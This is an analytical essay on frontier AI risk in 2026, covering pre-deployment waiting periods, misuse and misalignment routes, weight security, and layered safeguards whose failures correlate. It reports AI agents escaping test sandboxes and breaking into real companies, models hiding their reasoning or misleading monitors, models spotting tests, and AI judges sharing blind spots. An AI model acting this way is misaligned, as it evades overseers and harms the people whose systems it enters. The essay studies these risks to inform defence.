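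### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that slow human work automatically created "buffers" between models, periods when researchers could study new abilities and improve their tests. He expects full automation to remove these buffers and produce at least one large jump in capability every 24 hours. Few published estimates go that far, but even with much slower progress, developers would have to replace the buffers deliberately.

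Anthropic is trialing a 14-day wait that it hopes will give human researchers time to examine each new model. Mynavi News reports that staff may still use the model for safety and security work during that time if they have found it safe to use internally.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of about 60 to 90 days, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and to let a government agency extend it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may also lengthen its own wait over time. Amodei said AI could not yet build its successors without people but might soon be able to. A long wait is easier for a company to accept if its rivals have to wait too, which may be why the legal proposal is so much stricter than the trial.

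A waiting period limits progress most when progress is fastest. If each model had to help build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, even if training took no time. A 60-day wait would allow six and a 90-day wait four, while Hammond's daily jumps would produce 365 generations a year. At the current pace, the 14-day wait probably changes much less, because Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training weeks apart and researchers can keep using an older model while they wait.

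Fourteen days also leaves little time for learning. A developer that held one review a month would complete a review in only about half of these waiting periods. With 60 to 90 days, it could complete two or three and cut the remaining lapse rate by 19% to 27% before the new model began to speed up research. A developer could review more often, but two weeks might still be too short to find a fault like the one in Anthropic's tests, which the company missed for months.

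Leaders choose the waiting period, but staff have to carry it out. A permissions error could give the new model to a capabilities team on the first day. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety work, and compares the trial to written instructions that a coding agent can ignore. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside the company to have the same kind of access as employees and to check whether the company keeps its commitments, so they might catch a plain breach. They would find it harder to classify work that serves both safety and capabilities. For example, fixing a training task so that a model can't cheat on it makes the model safer, but it can also make the next model more capable.

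## Does it matter whether the danger is misuse or misalignment?

Misuse and misalignment lead to catastrophe by different routes, and leaders and staff get different chances to prevent each one. For example, waiting before using a new model in the research gives staff time to notice misalignment, but it does little to stop a customer who later wants the model's help with a weapon. Three routes involve misuse: people can misuse a product that the developer sells, steal a model's weights, or download weights that a developer has published. In the two misalignment routes, people lose control of a model either inside the company or after its release.

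All five routes begin with a decision to train a model capable of causing a catastrophe. As before, that decision alone doesn't make the result a leadership choice, so the table counts a leadership choice only if leaders knew of a danger in that part of the work and accepted it.

| Route | A leadership choice | An operational lapse | What the route needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a released product | Releasing a dangerous model with safeguards known to be weak | A test that misses a dangerous ability, or a filter that fails | Either one |
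| Misuse of stolen weights | Training a dangerous model with security known to be weak | A hole in security that nobody has closed | Nearly always a lapse, often with a choice |
| Misuse of openly published weights | Publishing a model known to be dangerous | A test that misses the danger | Usually a choice; no lapse is necessary |
| Loss of control inside the company | Training or using a model that has shown signs of misalignment | A faulty training task or an unsealed sandbox | Either one, though the incidents of 2026 mostly had both |
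| Loss of control after release | Releasing a model despite such signs | A test that fails to reveal them | Either one |

A few disasters would need neither, for example if an attacker got past safeguards that everyone had good reason to trust.

### Misuse of a released product

Developers now decide who may use a model partly by measuring what malicious users could do with it. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. In one test, Astra found and exploited two previously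 unknown flaws.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, but with different levels of access. The general version refuses many requests for help with hacking. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced abilities, with a wider programme for defensive security work to follow. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue, so its leaders have both commercial and public-spirited reasons to widen that access.

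When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past the model itself, so OpenAI also uses separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts. The company published these figures and judged that the safeguards as a whole had reduced the risk enough. If an attacker succeeds with a kind of trick that OpenAI knew could work, its leaders will have accepted that risk, but if the attacker succeeds because someone misconfigured a filter, the failure is an operational lapse.

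Anthropic takes a similar approach to biology. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos has a different level of safeguards.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

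Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.1 in September. In an outside review, MCNAIR explains that the question was whether the model could replace the extremely specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of was from May, three months before the release. If the conclusion is wrong because a test missed something, the error will be a lapse. But leaders who have read that the judgement is unclear also know that relying on it carries some risk.

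### How much AI helps a novice in the laboratory

These thresholds matter less if models give attackers little practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this in a physical laboratory, which took place between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the ordinary internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

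The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks, which together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly every session, the one clear difference was that 80% of those with AI grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of those without.

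Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data therefore fit anything from a modest handicap to a substantial benefit. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so AI may have helped people get started even when they didn't finish. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

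So few people completed the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete them. With the completion rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial also tested novices using models that are now more than a year old. It supplied the laboratory and materials, and some of its tasks were simpler than the real work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. They suggest that experts may benefit more than novices because experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns expert teams, which the trial did not study.

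The result is still some evidence against the fear that the models of 2025 could turn any determined amateur into a weapon maker. Because the models had no filters, the result applies to stolen or published weights as well as to products. It is much less reassuring about hacking, where a model can carry out the attack itself and no one needs laboratory skills.

### How long secrecy helps

A model's measured danger now affects how carefully its developer guards it, as well as who can use it. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for Astra and encrypted its checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. These measures should make theft harder, but even perfect security keeps a capability from attackers only until someone else publishes an equally capable model.

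That may not take long. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag seems to be longer for hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai as the leading open model. Earlier tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months before. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at its release,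 but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

Securing a model's weights reduces risk less if another company soon publishes an equally capable model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a developer releases the first model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, and attackers with an unrestricted copy would have a 1% chance of succeeding each month. Another company publishes an equally capable model four months later. If a thief steals the first model on its release day, attackers can use it for the whole first year, and the chance of catastrophe that year is 11.4%. If the developer keeps its weights safe, attackers have only the last eight months, and the chance is 7.7%.

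Perfect security removes only about a third of the risk in this example. It would remove 57% if the lag before another company published a comparable model were seven months, and all of it if nobody ever published one. A short lag therefore weakens the case that leaks are the main source of risk, because much of the risk would come anyway from another company's decision to publish.

Security can still reduce the risk, though. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. Suppose defenders use the four months to halve the attackers' monthly chance of success. The risk over the year would then be 3.9% if the weights stay secure and 7.7% after a theft, so security would cut the risk by about half. A stolen model without safeguards is most dangerous in those first months, and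 even that short period could be enough for a catastrophe.

A thief could also gain more than four months, because the lag is measured from a model's release. Someone who stole a model three months before release would be about seven months ahead of open models. A thief with lasting access to a developer's systems could take each new model as it appeared and stay ahead indefinitely.

The lag may not stay short, either. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It tested only hacking, so the gap for biological weapons could be quite different. Developers of open models could also stop publishing their most dangerous ones, by choice or because governments require it. This greater caution by other leaders would make security matter more, because stolen weights would stay ahead of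 open models for longer.

### When the developer publishes the weights

Publishing a dangerous model can enable misuse even if nobody steals anything and staff carry out the release without error. As with a theft, the developer can't take the model back, and AISI points out that anyone can remove its built-in safeguards. The open models AISI tested had few working safeguards to begin with, and their refusals hardly slowed the testers down.

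This makes publishing a model the purest case of a leadership choice, provided the leaders know what the model can do. If they believe it is harmless because of a faulty test, they have made an ordinary mistake with unusually lasting consequences. The developer of a customer-facing product has some chance to correct such a mistake by adding a filter or closing an account.

Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware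 gang can.

Delangue's argument works best for weaknesses that defenders can repair quickly, but users remain exposed until they receive the repair. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Browser attacks are far less serious than mass death, but the same delay would matter in a hospital or a power station. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk reportedly doesn't cover open models, so for now their developers largely decide whether to publish them.

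### Why keeping a model in-house is not enough

Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but a misaligned model can act against its developer's intentions as soon as it has tools and a task. OpenAI says the danger of unauthorised actions applies as much to internal development as to external deployment. An unreleased model can still be stolen, and it still runs on the company's computers, where it may write the company's code and help train its own successor.

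Publicly released models can be better protected than internal ones. OpenAI tested its public safeguards after the attack on Hugging Face and believes they would have prevented it. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that was never meant for release, and treating it as carefully as a public product might have stopped them.

OpenAI has since moved in that direction. It delayed some of its larger reinforcement learning runs until 28 August, when it had stricter safety and security requirements in place for the training environment. Its monitors for Astra, which now resemble the ones it uses internally, check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. OpenAI says such monitors can't replace good alignment as models become more capable.

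Monitoring becomes less reliable if a model hides its reasoning. According to IBTimes UK (2026), the people who told Axios in November that unreleased models had become harder to control also said that some internal models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Their accounts are anonymous and give few details, so outsiders can't judge how serious the behaviour was.

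The companies were considering limiting advanced models to business, scientific and mathematical uses, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Fewer people could then misuse them. The limits would help less with misalignment, because a model could deceive its monitors while working on mathematics. The other option under discussion, to stop training new models, would also prevent the dangers that arise before release.

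Leaders who have heard such warnings and still give a model wide access inside the company have made a choice, even if the final failure is a permissions error, whereas those who have seen only clean test results may have had no reason to worry. As models get better at hiding their reasoning, these two cases will become harder to tell apart from outside the company, and perhaps from inside too.

### Losing control after release

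A misaligned model has many more opportunities to cause harm once it is released. Customers connect it to their own email, code and payment systems, and rare misbehaviour that never appeared in testing may show up among millions of tasks. But the developer of a closed model can watch for trouble and switch the model off, as long as it hasn't copied itself elsewhere.

OpenAI's main reassurance about Astra came from a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a model could also score zero because it recognised the trap. OpenAI later found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to recognise tests, which makes this explanation harder to dismiss for newer models.

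Misuse and misalignment can also combine. Grey and Segerie point out that people can make a model misaligned by corrupting its training. Someone who strips the safeguards from stolen or published weights also removes the monitoring that might have caught the model acting on its own. A person who intended only to break into a bank could then lose control of the model.

### The routes each view depends on

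The operational view relies most on the theft of model weights, because theft almost always requires a lapse. But theft accounts for less of the total risk if open models are only a few months behind the leading closed ones. Defenders then have to rely more on lapses inside companies, such as unsealed sandboxes and faulty training tasks, for which the incidents of 2026 provide evidence.

The leadership view relies most on cases where a company loses control of a model internally. Leaders decide how capable a model to train and how much freedom to give it, even if they never release it. If a model becomes good enough at finding unknown flaws, even careful staff may be unable to contain it, so the decision to train it matters more than how well the staff work. Publishing a model's weights is a clearer example of a leadership choice, but models with published weights are usually less capable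 than the best closed ones.

Which decisions a person worries about should therefore depend on which danger they fear. Someone who mainly fears misuse has good reason to focus on who gets access and which weights developers publish. Security also matters more to them the further open models fall behind closed ones. A promise to keep a model private does little to reassure someone who mainly fears misalignment. For them, the important decisions come earlier, when leaders choose what to train and where to use it.

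## Do several layers of protection multiply, or fail together?

A developer can use several layers of protection against either misuse or misalignment, so that a disaster happens only if all of them fail. Engineers call this defence in depth. A nuclear plant depends on reliable equipment, instruments that detect trouble, and emergency plans. An AI developer might train a model to refuse harmful requests, and also filter its output, run it in a sandbox, and monitor what it does there.

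The psychologist James Reason compared layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that layer fails, and an accident normally happens only when holes in every slice line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, favour using several layers for AI because no known method is dependable enough on its own. But they warn that this works only if the layers fail under different conditions.

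Ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time can be much safer or much riskier than one method that fails 1% of the time. If the ten fail independently, their failure rates multiply, and all of them fail together only once in ten billion times. If they all fail in exactly the same conditions, the risk stays at 10%, ten times that of the single method. Few people work out where a real system lies between these extremes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers but nobody says how much protection each one adds.

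If the layers fail independently, a single lapse is much less worrying. With three layers that each fail 10% of the time, an open internet connection might disable one, but the other two would both fail only 1% of the time. If one cause can disable all three, that cause matters more than any single layer. The two views then disagree about whether the shared cause is more likely to be a leader's decision or an operational lapse.

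### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Reliability engineers often describe shared causes with a number called the beta factor, or *β*. It is the probability that when one layer fails, the cause disables the others too. If each of three layers fails with probability *p*, the chance that all three fail is roughly

*P* ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)³.

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers three separate failures at the same time. If *p* and *β* are both 10%, the first term is 1% and the second is about 0.07%. The total, 1.07%, is more than ten times the 0.1% for independent layers.

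| Number of layers | Independent layers | *β* = 10% | *β* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 1.81% | 5.25% |
| Three | 0.1% | 1.07% | 5.01% |
| Four | 0.01% | 1.01% | 5.00% |

When *β* is 10%, a second layer greatly reduces the risk, but a fourth barely reduces it further, and no number of layers could bring it below 1%. Halving *β* would reduce the risk with three layers to about 0.59%. A developer that already has three layers should therefore look for what those layers have in common before adding a fourth.

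A lapse that removed one of the three layers would raise the risk from 1.07% to 1.81%. If the shared cause were certain to occur, every layer would fail every time.

The formula assumes that all the layers are equally reliable, that any shared cause disables every layer, and that all other failures are independent. It also assumes that *β* stays the same as the developer adds layers, which would be wrong if a new layer worked in a completely different way from the others. The 10% values are only illustrations.

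Some shared causes weaken the layers without disabling them. For example, a developer might rush half of its releases, and each of three layers might fail in 18% of the rushed releases and 2% of the others. Each layer's average failure rate would still be 10%, and within each group the layers would fail independently. But all three would fail in 0.29% of releases, nearly three times the 0.1% found by multiplying the average rates, and almost all of these failures would be in rushed releases. A fourth layer with the same failure rates would still help, cutting the figure to about 0.05%. The best remedy depends on how the shared cause works as well as how common it is.

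### One testing partner, four developers

Irregular, the partner behind the tests in which Claude models broke into real companies, also tested models for other developers. Three of them later reported break-ins during its tests. (The attack on Hugging Face was a separate matter, since those agents escaped from OpenAI's own sandboxes.)

OpenAI says that Irregular was running hacking exercises that were supposed to be isolated, but a misconfiguration let the models reach the public internet. Martin's (2026) *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that in early August Meta confirmed Irregular's involvement in its own incident. Google did the same in September. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular.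 In one case the fictional target had the same name as a real company, as in the exercise that misled Claude Opus 4.7.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario and was fixed by the firm before Anthropic's announcement. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents, and the fourth incident dates from January. Irregular may mean that several exercises shared the same faulty set-up. Either way, the fault seems to have persisted for months.

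Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that one misconfigured test environment from a shared supplier is a problem of managing suppliers, whereas four companies independently losing control of four models would be evidence about what models can do. Constantin is right about the open connections, which should count as one failure rather than four, but the argument is less convincing about the models' behaviour. Irregular's mistake explains how the models reached the internet, but Anthropic's own experiments suggest that misalignment helps explain what Mythos 5 did there.

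The beta factor describes layers inside one company, whereas a shared supplier links different companies and affects risk differently. Suppose four developers each have a 10% chance per year of testing a model on a machine with an open connection. If their faults are independent, at least one developer has the fault in about 34% of years, and all four have it in only 0.01%. If the fault instead comes from a supplier they all share, all four have it in 10% of years and none have it in the rest.

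When developers share a supplier, failures therefore occur in fewer years but affect more developers at once. If a single escaped model could cause a catastrophe, sharing might be safer, provided the shared supplier was as careful as separate ones would have been. Sharing also means that one fix protects every customer. But it is more dangerous if containing one developer's model requires help from others that are still in control of theirs.

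Customers can also learn from one another's failures if someone tells them about those failures. Constantin reports that Irregular informed the developers in late July, but the developers disclosed separately over the next seven weeks. When Martin asked in August whether any other clients were affected, a spokesperson declined to give details. Google's confirmation came six weeks later.

### How Anthropic came to rely on one layer

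Irregular's mistake would probably have done less harm if Anthropic had used other protections. Anthropic admitted in August that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", namely the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but it usually only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards.

A system with one layer of protection fails as often as that layer does, which in the example is 10% of the time. Adding a second layer with a *β* of 10% would cut the risk by more than four-fifths. For these tests, then, the lack of a backup was a bigger problem than any correlation between backups.

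Anthropic has since added live monitoring as a second layer. It would like partners to use a second sandbox when they have a model probe the first for weaknesses before a test. It is also building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, a lapse that could remove several layers at once.

Anthropic also reviewed its recent internal tests. It found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. In the tests that ran inside its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden resources. This is mildly encouraging, although Anthropic doesn't say how much other layers of protection contributed and how much was luck.

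More layers won't help as much if they can make the same mistake, as when one of Anthropic's monitors accepted a model's mistaken reasoning.

### When similar models do the work and the checking

AI companies increasingly use models to write code, review it and look for weaknesses in it. Anthropic has also used Claude to search the records of Claude's own tests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that this undermines the usual reason for having separate stages, which is that a human reviewer may catch what a programmer overlooked because the two think differently. If closely related models write and review the code, the reviewer is likely to miss the same flaws as the writer.

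Programs that people write separately can also fail together. Software engineers had hoped to make software reliable by running several separately written versions of a program and taking a majority vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without communicating. On a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

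Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial screening. Across a million test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so switching models or programming languages didn't necessarily avoid them.

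The programs were still more reliable together. A single program failed an average of 387 times, while a group of three that decided by majority vote failed an average of 131 times. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, so that their failure probabilities multiplied, the average group would have failed less than once in the million cases, a reduction of more than 800-fold instead of about threefold.

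The problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When one model graded another's work, it tended to overrate models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, because it shared some of their mistakes.

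This could cancel out some of the benefit of better models. If each of three layers fails 10% of the time and *β* is 10%, the combined risk is 1.07%. Suppose a new generation of models halves each layer's failure rate to 5% but raises *β* to 50%. The combined risk rises to about 2.5%, so the layers together protect less well even though each one fails half as often. Kim and colleagues' results come from multiple-choice questions, which are very different from monitoring a dangerous agent, so they don't provide a reliable value for *β*. They do suggest that developers can't assume *β* will stay constant.

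*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured failures in something closer to a real safety system, the checks that decide whether an AI agent may take a proposed action, such as deleting a database. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 cases where they should have blocked the action. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the cases, but both missed 5.2%. In the beta-factor formula, that corresponds to a *β* of about 46%.

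Pairing a judge with a different kind of check worked much better. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of the cases and one of the judges missed 10.5%, but together they missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The rules look for patterns in the text and don't use a language model, so they make different mistakes than the judge does.

Yang also found that improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the whole system. Adding rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but when the layer was combined with any three of the judges, the system caught nothing new, because the judges already caught those cases. A developer that tests each layer separately could spend money on such an improvement and believe its system was safer.

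These results come from cases in which nobody was trying to defeat the checks, and an attacker might exploit a weakness that those cases didn't include. Some actions are also hard to judge. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the similarity between judges' errors to difficult cases, depending on the measure of difficulty and the definition of a miss. A more varied set of judges might still fail on the hardest cases, which may also matter most.

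### Whether methods for aligning AI share their weaknesses

The studies of judges and coding agents measured current models' mistakes. Dung and Mai tried to look ahead to methods for preventing catastrophes involving much more capable AI. They compared seven alignment methods with seven conditions in which the methods might fail.

Three of the methods are relatively cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer. In the second, another AI does some or all of the rating. The third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai think all three could fail in five of the same conditions:

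- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Checking a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

A company that used all three methods might therefore seem to have three protections, but just one of these conditions could defeat them all.

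Other methods seem to fail in different ways. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, which might expose a model that is pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering finds and adjusts patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Dung and Mai think the two are promising together because each might cover most of the other's weaknesses, but they don't know whether debate would work in practice or how much of it a model would need.

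Two more methods avoid many of the shared weaknesses. "Scientist AI" would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own, and iterated amplification would have people break hard tasks into simpler ones for weaker AI systems. Dung and Mai expect companies to resist both because they carry a higher "safety tax", their term for the drawbacks of making a system safe, which often include worse performance. A private company that accepts those drawbacks may fall behind, so they suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to try these methods.

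Dung and Mai describe their comparison as exploratory, and it is based on judgements rather than measured failure rates. In their table, deception and collusion between AI systems are not weaknesses of iterated amplification, but in their discussion they say the method may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring, safety tests and governance, which might fail for different reasons. Two methods with the same weakness won't necessarily fail at the same time. The analysis is more useful as a list of things to test than as an estimate of *β*.

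Even so, if the cheap methods share their weaknesses and the more independent ones cost more, leaders decide how much independence to pay for. Engineers could carry out every cheap method perfectly, and a single cause could still make them all fail. Dung and Mai also list rapid jumps in capability as a possible weakness of most of the methods, and leaders have some control over the pace of development.

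### Who controls the link

In the three-layer example with a *β* of 10%, about 93% of disasters come from the shared cause. If that cause is a decision by leaders, most of the risk traces back to them, even though investigators could find an operational explanation for each of the three failed protections after every disaster. If it is a faulty configuration that every layer depends on, the same 93% supports the operational view. The arithmetic shows how much the shared cause matters, but identifying that cause requires looking inside the company.

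| What the layers share | How they could fail together | Which view this tends to support |
|---|---|---|
| A testing partner | One wrong setting affects every test, and each company assumes that the other has checked it | Operational |
| A model family | The model that does the work and the model that checks it have the same blind spot | Operational if nobody noticed; leadership if managers accepted the risk to save money |
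| A deadline | Reviewers, testers and security staff all run short of time | Leadership, if those in charge knew |
| A budget | One cut weakens several safety teams | Leadership, if those in charge knew |
| A chief executive | One person can overrule every team's warning | Leadership |

The last row is the simplest case. Suppose three teams examine a model separately and all advise against releasing it. Their independence makes the advice more reliable, but it provides no extra protection if one person, such as the chief executive, can overrule all three. A board or regulator with its own power to stop the release would add a layer, unless it depended on that person for its information.

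Deadlines and budgets are more ambiguous because they usually weaken protections without disabling them, as in the example of the rushed releases. Anthropic's vetting backlog in the spring of 2026 looks somewhat similar, because the same pace strained both the automated reviews and the people who judged their warnings.

Layers of protection can become linked without anyone choosing to link them. In Yang's experiment, one AI service used a different version of a model from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the only trace was a single field in the record of each call. A developer could pay for two different models to check each other and, through a similar substitution, end up with one model doing both jobs. Its leaders would have made the right decision, but the second layer would no longer add much, and the developer would only find out by keeping careful records.

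The problem with the shared testing partner also began as an operational one, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection. By late September, all four developers had publicly acknowledged their incidents and Irregular had traced them to one issue. Leaders who still rely on an outside partner's settings as the only barrier around a capable model would now be knowingly accepting a risk.
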